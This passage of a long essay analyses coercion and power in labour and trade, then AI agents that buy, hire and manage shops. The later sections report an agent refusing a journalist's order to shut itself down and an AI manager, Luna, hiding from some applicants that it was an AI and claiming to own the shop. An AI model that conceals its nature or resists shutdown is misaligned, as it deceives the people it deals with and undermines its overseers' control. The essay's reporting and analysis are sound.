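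People in the second group, who received $300 and training, worked steadier hours and earned 33% more than those who received nothing. Applicants preferred working for themselves to the factory when they could overcome the obstacles to it. Lacking a fairly small sum of money had kept them from a better way to live. This is good evidence for Bowles and Gintis's separate claim that people without wealth often work for others because they cannot finance anything else.

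This is weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone received the money. One new market stall may do well, but five hundred would compete for the same customers. Cohen would say that each applicant might be able to leave factory work, even though they could not all leave together.

The study also complicates Munger's defence of sweatshops, because after a year the offer of a factory job had left people no richer and less healthy. Munger could still fairly say that a factory helps someone through a bad month, and that closing it would take this help away. But workers may have underestimated the health risk, in which case taking the job does not show that it made them better off. If they knew the risk and took the job anyway, their other options must have been very bad.

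The high rate of quitting does not show that workers had entered the factories freely, because their circumstances may have changed after they were hired. Someone might take a dangerous job after a crop fails, when she has no acceptable alternative, and be able to leave only once her brother lends her money.

### Could better data tell us whether workers are coerced?

Suppose economists studied two mining valleys and found that a 10% pay cut would make the same share of miners quit at each firm, that the miners earned the same rents, and that dismissed miners ended up equally poor. If only one of the firms had driven out its rivals, Zimmerman would call only that firm's job offers coercive. Identifying that firm would take historical evidence, because the economists' measurements would be the same in both valleys.

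Other accounts depend on different additional facts, and some also require a moral judgement that facts can't settle. If an Ethiopian woman accepts a factory job after her small business fails, a labour economist could more or less find out whether she had the nearly equivalent alternatives that Friedman required. Researchers can use surveys to find out what she would have eaten and where she would have slept without the job, but to apply Cohen's or Olsaretti's account, someone must still decide how bad an option must be before it is unacceptable. Olsaretti's account also depends on the woman's reasons for taking the job, and Garnett's depends on what the manager was trying to do.

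Wertheimer's test depends on what the factory owed the worker, and Nozick's depends on whether anyone violated her rights. So evidence that her outside option was worth half what Nozick had thought would give him no reason to change his mind.

The evidence is still useful to people who have settled on a definition. Someone who accepts Garnett's account, for example, can use the studies to identify which workers are likely to have only one acceptable offer. That person should worry more about an Ethiopian applicant without $300 than about a student in Bonn with a large job rent.

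The studies also measure different kinds of dependence, which can move in opposite directions. Anyone who combined quit rates, job rents and the income of the unemployed into a single coercion score would have to decide how much each one counts, which is the moral judgement the score was supposed to replace.

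## Can trades that everyone accepts leave someone under another's control?

A worker who earns an enforcement rent has something to lose, which gives her employer power over her. The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar kind of power between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), four decades before Bowles and Gintis wrote about firms. He wanted to explain how Nazi Germany had gained influence over its smaller neighbours by trading with them.

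If Bulgaria gains by selling its crops to Germany, it loses that gain when Germany stops buying, and any government can stop trade at its own border. The deals that make Bulgaria richer therefore also give Germany power over it. By 1938, more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, while Bulgaria supplied only one or two percent of Germany's imports, so ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. Germany didn't need to cheat its neighbours to gain this power, and often paid them more than the world price, which made it harder for them to find another buyer as good.

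Suppose Bulgaria gains 100 a year by selling to Germany and could gain 70 by selling to other countries. Germany can then threaten it with a loss of 30. If Bulgarian farmers switch to crops that only Germans want, the gain may rise to 120 while the alternative falls to 40, and the threatened loss grows to 80. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, argue that specialisation and economies of scale generally increase the gains from integration, but also increase a dominant country's power because other partners become poor substitutes for it. A country can protect itself by keeping up its trade with others, but it then gives up some of the gains.

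The economist Barry Eichengreen recounts that few economists cited Hirschman's book for decades. Economists have now returned to it. Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less influence than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025).

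In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his earlier work for paying too little attention to how the weaker side responds. A small country may concentrate on ending its dependence while the large country is busy with other things. Similarly, Ruth may spend every evening looking for a way out of a job that her manager hardly thinks about.

### Power as the other side of dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed a rule that covers lovers and playmates as well as firms and nations:

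P(A over B) = D(B on A).

A's power over B is how much of B's resistance A could overcome. It equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Power therefore belongs to a relationship, not a person. A manager who can make Ruth work on Sundays may have no power over her neighbour, and his bank may have power over him.

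Emerson also denied that equal dependence cancels power out. If Ruth and the bakery would each suffer badly without the other, each can still make the other do a great deal. If Ruth depends on the bakery more than it depends on her, four changes would make them more equal:

- Ruth comes to care less about what the job gives her.
- She finds another way to get it.
- The bakery comes to value her work more.
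- The bakery loses its alternatives to her, for example because all the bakers join a union.

He contrasted these changes with "cost reduction", in which the weaker person changes her values so that giving in hurts less. Ruth might come to believe that good bakers work on Sundays. She would then resent the demand less, but the manager could make new demands as easily as before. A worker's contentment is therefore poor evidence that nobody controls her.

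The rule describes A's potential power, and A may be unable to use all of it. Another person's dependence on A gives A control only if A can attach conditions to what he provides. For example, a patient depends on her surgeon for her life, but the law and the hospital would stop him from making her paint his house before he operates.

### The landlord, the labourer and the merchant

An employer who threatens to withdraw a rent at least provides that rent himself, but the economist Kaushik Basu described a landlord who threatens a labourer with losing something that somebody else provides.

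*One Kind of Power* (Basu 1986) describes a labourer who buys goods from a merchant. A landlord who buys more from the same merchant offers the labourer work. Economists had usually assumed that the most a greedy landlord could do was offer terms barely better than no job. Basu's landlord also makes it known that he will stop buying from the merchant if the labourer refuses the job and the merchant still serves him. This is a triadic threat, because it works through a third party.

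Suppose that trading with the merchant is worth 10 to the labourer, and that the landlord's job is worth −6, because the pay does not make up for the work. The labourer's possible outcomes are:

| Situation | Worth to the labourer |
|---|---|
| There is no landlord | 10 |
| He accepts the job | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| He refuses and the merchant shuns him | 0 |

He takes the job and ends with 4. More generally, let m be what he gains from the merchant and v what the job is worth by itself. An ordinary employer has to offer a job with v ≥ 0, but this landlord needs only

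m + v ≥ 0.

The landlord could lower the job's value to the labourer to −10 before the labourer would refuse it. In Basu's model the landlord does this, which leaves the labourer no better off than if he traded with nobody.

Governments make threats of this kind too. Under the Helms-Burton Act, the United States pressures Cuba by threatening to act against other countries for trading with or investing in it.

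### Does the landlord coerce him?

By Nozick's test, the labourer accepts the job voluntarily, because the landlord has a right to choose whom he buys from, the merchant has a right to choose whom he sells to, and neither touches the labourer or his property.

Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, thinks this answer is wrong. He recalls how three men robbed him of a cheap watch at knifepoint when he was a student in Delhi. He chose his life over the watch, but the robbers had taken away his option of keeping both. The landlord similarly takes away the labourer's option of trading only with the merchant.

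In his earlier paper, Basu imagined that the three people live on separate islands and that the landlord and the labourer have not yet met. The labourer has 10 before they meet and 4 afterwards, so the landlord's proposal is a threat on the statistical baseline. This is less clear in a real village, where the landlord has always been there and everyone knows his reputation, so the labourer may never have been able to count on the 10.

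By 2007, Basu had a reason not to judge coercion by what people can expect. Suppose a man walks through a dangerous neighbourhood with an even chance of getting home with everything, which is worth 100 to him, or with nothing. On average, he can expect to keep 50. A mugger takes only his watch, worth 40, so he gets home with 60. That is more than he could expect, but the mugger still coerced him. Basu therefore uses a moral baseline, under which the landlord coerces the labourer if the labourer has a right to what he gains from the merchant.

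A libertarian will deny that the labourer has any such right, since the merchant owes him nothing. She can also point to consumer boycotts, which have the same form. Suppose shoppers tell a store that they will go elsewhere if it stocks shirts from a factory that beats its workers. The factory owner loses a customer through a triadic threat, but hardly anyone thinks he has grounds for complaint. Basu accepts that to distinguish the shoppers from the landlord, we have to say what the factory owner and the labourer were each entitled to, because the pattern of threats is the same in both cases.

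The example also challenges the non-worseness claim that Munger relies on. The trade seems to leave the labourer no worse off, since he prefers the job to refusing it. But refusing is worth nothing to him only because the landlord has arranged for the merchant to shun him. The trade leaves him 6 worse off than he would be if the landlord were absent.

Nozick used this second kind of comparison to discuss blackmail in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A victim who pays for silence would be just as well off if the blackmailer did not exist, so Nozick called the exchange unproductive and held that the blackmailer may charge only for what he gives up by keeping silent. The labourer would be better off if the landlord did not exist. Nozick was discussing which exchanges may be forbidden, not which are voluntary, so it does not follow that he would have called the labourer coerced. But libertarians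 can use his comparison to object to the landlord without accepting Basu's view of coercion. Some supporters of the market go further. *Dyads, Triads, and the Theory of Exchange*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, accepts that three-party exchanges mix liberty and coercion.

### Would the merchant really join in?

Suppose the merchant earns 30 from the landlord and 8 from the labourer. He would like to keep both customers, but if he must choose, he will keep the landlord, even if he has no grudge against the labourer.

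The landlord's reason for carrying out his threat is less clear. If the labourer refuses the job and the merchant serves him anyway, the landlord gains nothing by giving up the goods he wanted to buy. If the merchant and the labourer both realise this, the merchant will keep serving the labourer, and the labourer will refuse the job. Basu admitted the problem in a footnote. He kept the threat in his model because people do make such threats, and because the stricter ways of solving games ruled them out.

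Economists have since found better answers. In *A new and robust subgame perfect equilibrium in a model of triadic power relations*, Hatlebakk (2002) assumes that the landlord, merchant and labourer deal with one another repeatedly. The solution is subgame perfect, meaning nobody ever has to act against his own interest to carry out his plan. The merchant has a positive reason to take part because he receives a share of the landlord's extra profit. The labourer does as badly as in Basu's model.

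*Triadic power relations in rural Nepal* (Hatlebakk, 2011) shows that if there are several merchants, the threat is credible even when everyone meets only once, presumably because the landlord loses little by punishing one merchant and buying from another. If so, competition among merchants helps the landlord, although we would expect it to protect the labourer. Hatlebakk also used survey data to relate wages in rural Nepal to the number of landlords, the distance to merchants and outside markets, and the characteristics of the labourers. The results support the triadic model, and landlords' influence through merchants depends on how many landlords there are. This evidence is indirect, since wages can follow the predicted pattern without any threats, and villages far from a merchant probably differ from others in many ways.

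### Obedience without a ruler

Basu also showed that a threat through third parties can work when nobody is in charge. Suppose people consider someone disloyal if he refuses to pay a tax to the king or if he deals with a disloyal person. Refusing to pay saves him n, the king's punishment costs him k, and being shunned by everyone costs him d. If he expects everyone else to stay loyal, he will pay whenever

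n < k + d.

This can hold even if k is zero. People shun the disloyal because they fear being shunned themselves if they don't, so the king need not punish anybody. Basu compares this to Václav Havel's account of a greengrocer in communist Eastern Europe who displays a slogan he does not believe in. The superiors who would harass him for removing it may not believe in it either.

This example helps answer whether there can be power that nobody exercises. The people in it have no single master, but each faces threats from particular people, his neighbours.

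A person can also become powerful by arranging trades that benefit everyone involved. In Basu's last model, each official controls one kind of licence and wants another kind, but feels too guilty to sell his own. A fixer asks each official for favours and gets him the licence he wants. If a licence is worth 5 to an official and each improper favour costs him 2 in guilt, he can do two favours, one for a colleague and one for the fixer, and still gain 1. The fixer starts with nothing and ends up with the licences he wants. Each official complies because he believes the fixer can get the others to comply. The officials have little to complain about, but the people who were waiting in line for the licences have good reason to object.

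### Can competition stop employers from dominating workers?

Pettit's account of domination explains what might be wrong with such power even when nobody abuses it. In the standard republican example, a slave is unfree even if his kind master lets him do as he likes. In Pettit's later work, free people are those who can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

Pettit argued in "Freedom in the Market" (2006) that in a well-functioning labour market, no worker is at the mercy of a particular employer, because she can leave for another if he mistreats her. He also thought that a distribution of property that nobody designed can restrict people without dominating them, much as a mountain range does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Taylor as a republican who endorses markets even more strongly.

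Emerson's rule supports Pettit in one respect, because an employer has no power over Ruth if she does not depend on it. But even with twenty bakeries in town, Ruth still depends on her employer if all of them pay enforcement rents. To leave easily, she would also need something to live on until she found another job. Pettit could accept this, since he has defended a basic income on republican grounds.

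The political theorist Alex Gourevitch thinks that even being able to quit easily would not free workers from employers' control. *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (2015), his study of nineteenth-century American labour reformers such as the Knights of Labor, defends their view that a worker who can leave one employer only for another still depends on employers. The Knights wanted workers to own their workplaces cooperatively.

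Pettit is right about demands that only some employers make, and Gourevitch is right about demands that they all make. If Ruth's manager orders her to attend his church, she can move to a bakery without that rule. But if every bakery requires its staff to take orders from a manager they did not choose, changing jobs will not free her from that requirement. Pettit could still ask who dominates her, since no single baker can decide what the others require.

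Employers can gain control over a worker by acting together. After the Pullman strike of 1894, American railroads kept blacklists of strikers, so a man who lost his job at one company could not get work at the others. A blacklist works much like Basu's triadic threat. A worker who had depended on employers in general comes to depend on whichever employer can put his name on the list.

### Anderson's private governments

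In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson argued that most American workplaces are governments, because some people in them give orders and punish those who disobey. She called them private because workers have no say in how their bosses govern and cannot hold them to account. American employers can generally fire workers for any reason or none, with exceptions such as racial discrimination. In many places they can fire a worker for what she says or whom she supports politically in her own time.

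Anderson pointed out that Adam Smith and Thomas Paine defended markets partly because they expected many more people to work for themselves. Large factories prevented this, but people kept using the old arguments to defend an economy in which most workers have a boss. She mocked the idea that workers are free because they can quit, writing that by the same reasoning Mussolini was not a dictator, since Italians could emigrate.

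Changing jobs is usually much easier than changing countries, so the comparison is unfair to employers. But it shows that having a right to leave is different from having a say. Ruth may have good reasons both to stay at a bakery and to want some control over how it treats her.

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same volume with "Work Isn't So Bad after All". He argued that firms compete for workers on conditions as well as pay, so a firm that humiliates its staff has to pay them more or lose them. Some workers may also prefer higher pay to more freedom at work. Cowen added that employers sometimes restrict one worker to protect others, as when they dismiss someone for racist remarks. He also doubted that Anderson had shown abuse to be common.

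Dube, Naidu and Reich's survey of Walmart workers supports part of this argument, because the workers would give up pay for dignity. But it also suggests that Walmart has monopsony power, which weakens the competition Cowen relies on. German workers misjudged what other firms would pay them, and outsiders probably find it even harder to learn how a manager treats his staff.

Competition might also lead employers to treat workers better without reducing employers' power to mistreat them. If Ruth would value protection against arbitrary dismissal, Cowen's argument implies that some bakery should offer it in exchange for slightly lower pay. But an applicant who asks for such protection may seem to expect to need it, so she has a reason not to ask. The lack of such contracts is therefore only weak evidence that workers do not want them.

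### Does agreeing to a job mean agreeing to the power that grows in it?

Suppose when Ruth joined the bakery, she could have left for another job at no loss. Ten years later, she has skills that only this bakery uses, a house nearby and no recent experience anywhere else. Leaving would now cost her $30,000. She chose every step, and the bakery did nothing to trap her.

Ruth accepted a risk of becoming dependent on the bakery, but she did not agree to everything her manager might later do with that dependence. A libertarian can say that she could have seen this coming and asked for severance pay. People do consent to some bad outcomes by accepting a risk, and someone who buys a lottery ticket has no complaint when she loses, because losing is part of the terms. But Basu's walk through the dangerous neighbourhood was voluntary too, and he did not thereby consent to the mugging, which was a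 further choice by the mugger. Ruth's manager also makes a further choice when he uses her dependence. Unlike the mugger, he may be within his rights, so the comparison does not show that he coerces her, only that he cannot defend every new demand by saying that she agreed to take the job.

Workers do sometimes agree in advance to stay in a weak bargaining position. Until Congress outlawed the practice in 1932, American firms commonly used "yellow-dog contracts" to make recruits promise not to join a union. In Emerson's terms, a worker who made this promise gave up one way she might later have reduced her dependence on the firm.

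Basu argues for banning some contracts of this kind even when everyone signs them freely. Suppose signing benefits each worker by b, but the practice harms everyone by c once it is widespread. One more signature may make no noticeable difference to anyone, just as nobody can taste one more grain of sugar in coffee. So each worker signs, but if c > b, they all end up worse off than they would be under a ban. Basu applies this argument to contracts in which workers give up protection from sexual harassment. He leaves union rights for further study, though the argument seems to fit them, since a union that most workers have promised not to join can do little for the rest.

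The extreme case is a contract to become a slave. Nozick thought that a free society would allow it. According to Basu, John Stuart Mill at first objected that people cannot judge their interests over very long periods, a reason Basu calls rather arbitrary. But Mill's reason is useful for less extreme cases, because the longer a relationship lasts, the less a person knew about it when she agreed. Republicans object instead that a slave who volunteered still has a master. His consent may affect whether he can complain of a wrong, but it does not make him free.

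A person's consent at the start of an arrangement is poor evidence that she consents now, unless she could still leave on roughly the terms she had then. *One Kind of Slavery*, a book review, describes bonded labour, for example, in which workers take a loan, sometimes voluntarily, and must then work for the lender until they have repaid it, usually for a bare subsistence. Repayment can take a few months or a lifetime, and sometimes the debt passes to the worker's children, who never agreed to it.

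Courts could refuse to enforce any bargain between a strong party and a weak one, but Basu and Bornschein both warn that this would make it harder for the poor to borrow. A limit on how long a debt can bind someone to one employer would probably reduce lending to the poor by less, and would still let borrowers leave the employer once the limit is reached.

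## What have AI systems bought, hired and contracted for so far?

In the cases so far, the buyers, landlords and employers were people, or organisations that people ran. Since 2025, companies have also let AI agents spend money and hire workers. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model such as Anthropic's Claude, that uses other software to carry out tasks such as searching the web, sending messages or making payments. By December 2026, agents had managed shops, interviewed job applicants and offered strangers money to run errands. But people made many of the decisions that headlines credited to the agents.

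### Vending machines

Around the middle of 2025, the research company Andon Labs installed a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office and put an agent in charge of the business. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson thought that within six months the business was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But Anthropic concluded that its shop agents needed substantial human support even after it had given them better tools, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Petersson told NBC News that earlier vending agents kept buying stock without understanding how close they were to bankruptcy.

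Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a similar machine in their newsroom, talked its agent into giving away the entire stock. Being able to set prices gave the agent no power over customers who could buy their snacks elsewhere, and those customers had a good deal of control over the agent.

In another trial, a *Fortune* journalist told an Andon Labs agent to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. The journalist had no authority over the agent, so its refusal is little evidence of whether its owners could have switched it off.

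### Errands for strangers

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) names software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder, Patricia Tani, as its creators. A buyer describes a task, its location and the proof the worker must supply, then chooses a worker. The payment stays in escrow until the buyer approves the work. People can hire through the website, and agents can use software interfaces, including one that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

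The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes some of the first tasks. One agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Other buyers wanted a package collected from a post office, or offered $5 for photographs of things an AI would find fascinating or confusing.

Many more people have signed up to work through RentAHuman than there are tasks for them. In early December 2026, the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every task publicly visible on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. They found 303 tasks with room for 12,049 workers, or about one place for every 45 people. Buyers had filled few of those places. The paper gives a rate of 0.8%, but other figures in it imply about 2.4%.

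The Ars Technica reporter worked for two days and earned nothing. One of the two researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The buyer never accepted the application or paid. Escrow does not help a worker in this position, because the buyer gets what he wanted before he owes any money. Two bad experiences don't show that buyers usually cheat, but tasks are so scarce that most people with profiles have probably earned little or nothing.

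Buyers are on the short side of this market because there are so few tasks, but a worker usually loses little when a buyer withdraws one. The median payment in February was $25, and most tasks are single errands, so workers rarely have a continuing income to lose.

### How many of the buyers were agents?

Of the 303 tasks in February, 99 (32.7%) arrived through the channels for software. Agents may have decided to post fewer than 99, because a person can also use these channels or tell an agent exactly what to post. They may also have decided to post more, because the researchers would have counted an agent using an ordinary web browser as a person.

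They found several signs of automation. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system asked workers to phone organisations, including a public library, and send their answers to addresses, one of which was on the poster's own computer. Workers couldn't have reached that address, so a program probably wrote the listing. Even so, a person may well have written the program and chosen the library.

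*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and similar listings left 779 tasks, 404 of which buyers had already cancelled. Only 72 tasks had a label naming an agent or bot as the buyer, and they came from 20 displayed names. Nobody had verified the labels. They may also miss many agents, since in February the site labelled all 99 software-posted tasks as coming from a human, so workers could not tell from the label whether they were working for a person.

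Buyers on RentAHuman never meet the workers and cannot easily check their work, so they ask for proof. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of tasks required a photograph, 31% required proof of the worker's identity, and 19% required work, availability or evidence on separate occasions. This last requirement seemed more common when the buyer was an agent (39% against 17%), but the difference reversed when he excluded the name with the most agent listings.

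Workers can read these demands before applying and refuse them, but it is harder to find out what the buyer wants the results for. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, imagines an agent that tracks someone's movements by splitting the job into errands. One worker notes when the person leaves a building, another photographs an address, and neither knows that they are helping a stalker. Each has agreed to an errand, but hardly to the stalking. A human buyer could do the same, though an agent could divide and post the work much faster.

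We know little about the workers' alternatives. YeckehZaare collected no data from workers, and Mehta and Deshkumar mostly studied the listings. Some of the people who need the money most cannot use the site. When the JURIST writer signed up from Iran, he learned that tasks were not available in his country.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs moved on from vending machines to a shop, Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease, obtained the permits and gave an agent called Luna $100,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna's goal was to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and prices. It also found painters online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary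 of Bloomberg's reporting.

Luna wrote the job advertisement, interviewed 20 people and chose whom to hire. Petersson told Good Morning America that Luna made some offers after about three minutes and rejected other applicants who had very good résumés. Lichtenberg reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. Pirate Wires, which spoke to a part-time employee, reports three.

Andon Labs, however, is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," it wrote when it announced the shop, adding "For now." The company's staff handle personnel matters, including workers' pay when Luna cancels a shift. These human roles are hard to reconcile with Petersson's claim at a *Fortune* conference that his agents run businesses without a single human decision-maker.

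The shop has not made money, though Luna predicted a profit within three months. According to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash*, which draws on a report in *TIME*, the balance had fallen to $61,186 after five months. In September, a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers there.

Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona. Petersson says the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of the customers and called it the "Hall of Shame", which they would be unlikely to do if they feared their manager.

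### Did the applicants know that an AI was interviewing them?

Reports agree that Luna did not tell all the applicants in San Francisco that it was an AI, but they differ on how far it hid this. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reports that Luna never began by saying so and admitted it only when cornered. The summary of Bloomberg's reporting says only that Luna did not always tell candidates. When one candidate remarked in an interview that he could not see Luna's face because its camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

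RetailWire quotes Luna as saying it left the fact out of the advertisement because including it would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". That reason counts heavily against the omission, because applicants would want to know a fact that would deter them. An employer who hides such a fact may weaken their consent, as the mining firm does by hiding its accident record.

The damage depends on when they found out that an AI was hiring them, since someone who learns this during an interview can still turn down the job. Felix Johnson, one of the people Luna hired, told NBC News that after his interview he was impressed, "a little jarred and very surprised" that an AI had hired him. He then chose to work there, so at least his continued employment does not seem to rest on a mistake about who managed him. The painters and suppliers who dealt with Luna had less reason to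 care whether it was an AI, as long as they were paid.

### Who dismissed the late worker?

In August 2026, several outlets reported that Luna had fired an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes months of warnings and extra training, whereas LobsterBlog reports that Luna answered "no worries" to all 27 of the staff's late arrivals.

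A manager at Andon Labs then reopened the case by reminding Luna that the policy existed and that Luna had to enforce it. Luna first recommended a formal warning and, by LobsterBlog's account, recommended dismissal only after the manager asked a leading question. Other people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In *On Running a Real Business*, a page on Andon Market's website written in Luna's voice, the agent claims that it could "technically" fire someone, but nobody has yet seen it do so without human approval.

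The case also shows that Luna's power to recommend dismissal had little effect on the staff before then. Luna watched them through the shop's security system, but they had little reason to arrive on time as long as Luna forgot the rule they were breaking. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called his manager "a damn near non-entity" and said the job was the easiest he had ever had.

A later agent with a better memory would not have this weakness. Andon Labs' staff could also start approving its recommendations without checking them. The agent would then decide who keeps their job, even if the company still issued the dismissal letters.

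### Who is bound when an agent makes a contract?

Only someone the law recognises as a person can make a contract, own money or employ anyone. This includes adults and companies, which can hold property and go to court in their own names. No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, according to the JURIST article. So when an agent hires Ruth, her contract must be with someone else. The candidates listed in the article are the developer who built the agent, the company whose account it uses and the platform.

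In the United States, the contract will usually bind whoever uses the agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. Disputes are more likely when an agent agrees to something its user neither wanted nor foresaw. The user can say she never authorised the deal, and Ruth can answer that she did the work in good faith for an agent the user had chosen to let spend money.

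The workers at Andon Market know whom to sue, even though the shop's home page describes it as "AI-owned" and calls the AI, Luna, its owner. Luna cannot legally own anything. It also claimed to have signed the lease, though the law required a human to sign it.

It is less clear whether people who take tasks through RentAHuman are employees, with rights such as a minimum wage, or independent contractors. The JURIST article argues that their case for employee status is stronger the more exactly an agent prescribes the work. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber tightly controlled their work. But a Dutch appeals court has since reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers, and someone who does one $25 errand may have a weaker claim than either group of drivers.

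### Companies run by AI

In 1986, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaced its workers with machines and its managers with computers, then bought back all its own shares, leaving no humans in it. He thought outsiders would hardly notice. Current law makes this harder than it sounds. Delaware, for example, requires a company's directors to be human.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which people would own but AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate.

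The certificate is meant to identify the human behind an agent's action and to give the agents themselves a reason to behave well. Finding that human is difficult when many copies of several models work together, but each certificate would lead back to identifiable owners, who could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager that shares the A-corp's goals will avoid actions that could leave the A-corp owing damages. The manager will also give important permissions only to agents it trusts, and A-corps that choose badly will tend to go bankrupt.

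That incentive works only on agents that plan ahead and have something to lose. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter an A-corp that has spent its money, as with any insolvent company. Luna could not keep track of its own attendance policy, so it would probably not respond sensibly to the risk of damages, though Arbel and colleagues have more capable agents in mind.

For someone in Ruth's position, an A-corp would have a clear advantage over an anonymous buyer on RentAHuman, because she would know whom she had contracted with and could sue it for her wages. But its manager could take any lawful action, including dismissing her unless employment law prohibited it. Andon Labs chose to have people review Luna's decisions about staff. An A-corp's owners could choose not to, and an AI system could then decide whether Ruth kept a job she might need.

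## How should control that an AI system gains through trade, hiring or contracts be classified?

Suppose an A-corp, a proposed kind of company that people own and AI agents run, buys the bakery where Ruth works. Its AI manager can dismiss her without asking anyone. The AI may have gained this power without stealing, lying or threatening. People who agree on how it gained the power can still disagree about whether Ruth is free, and they will mostly divide as they did over human employers.

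### Four cases and six verdicts

An AI agent might gain control over resources or people in any of these ways:

- It rents computing power from a data centre at the posted price.
- It hires Ruth in a town where many other firms would take her.
- It pays bakers $600 a week when its rivals pay $500. Workers move to it, the rivals close, and it becomes the main buyer of labour in the region.
- It runs the only ordering system through which the region's shops can get supplies, and it admits a shop only if the shop stops dealing with one of the agent's competitors.

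The six accounts in the table were developed with people and human firms in mind, so the verdicts extend their reasoning to cases they did not discuss.

| Account | Rents computing power | Hires a worker with many offers | Becomes the main employer | Controls a needed service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, since it violated nobody's rights | Voluntary for Rothbard; perhaps not for Nozick or Hayek if people cannot live without the service |
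| Halean | Trivial coercion on both sides | Mild coercion on both sides | Strong coercion of workers | Strong coercion of shops |
| Marxian | No compulsion to sell labour | She must work for some employer | The same compulsion, with almost nowhere else to go | Competition puts pressure on the shopkeepers |
| Contested exchange | Little or no power | Power only if the job pays a rent | Power over anyone who would lose by dismissal | Power over any shop that would lose by exclusion |
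| Domination | None | Little, if she can easily leave | Yes, unless law or a union checks the agent | Yes, unless rules limit its conditions |
| Graduated (Zwolinski) | Trivial coercion | Mild coercion | Serious coercion | Serious coercion if shops have no good substitute |

Hardly anyone would object to the rented computing power. Hale would call the rental coercive, but he would also call buying a bag of peanuts coercive.

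The accounts lead to different classifications when the agent becomes the main employer. Suppose unemployment pay is $250 a week. While the rival bakeries were paying $500, Ruth would have lost $100 a week by moving to one of them. After they close, she would lose $350 a week by leaving, although her $600 wage and her contract haven't changed. The agent could now cut her pay to $300, and she would probably stay.

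Nozick and Rothbard would find nothing wrong here, because the agent only paid people more than its rivals did. Friedman would no longer call the worker's job safe from coercion, because the nearly equivalent alternatives have gone. By Bowles and Gintis's measure, the agent's power over her grew when the loss she faced rose from $100 to $350, and it would almost vanish if the agent cut her pay to $260. A Marxist would reply that she would still need the job as much as ever. Republicans such as Pettit would object as soon as the agent could cut her pay without answering to anybody, even before it did so.

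In the ordering-system case, the agent makes shops shun somebody else, which is a triadic threat like the one Basu's landlord makes. Rothbard would say that the agent is only declining to deal with the shops. Hayek's remedy for monopoly, requiring the same terms for every customer, would stop the agent from deciding whom a particular shop buys from, but not from charging a high price. The Marxian account applies less to shopkeepers than to workers, because shopkeepers own their businesses.

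### Consent, authority and acceptance

Someone who calls an agent's control consensual may be answering any of three questions:

- Did the counterparty consent?
- Did the people for whom the agent acts authorise what it did?
- Did people outside the trade accept the control that resulted?

Suppose a bakery owner tells her AI agent it may sign contracts worth up to $10,000. The agent offers Ruth a year's work for $30,000, and she accepts. Ruth has other offers and knows she is dealing with an AI, so her consent is sound, but the owner never authorised the contract. Arbel and colleagues point out that someone dealing with a company's human representative today may face the same difficulty, because the limits on his authority can depend on what the company told him in private.

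They propose a public register listing what each agent may do, up to what amount, in which market and until what date. Ruth could check the entry before signing and see that a contract for $30,000 exceeds the agent's limit, which would protect both her and the owner. The register would not make the agent's power over Ruth any more acceptable, since the owner could authorise every step by which the agent becomes the region's main employer.

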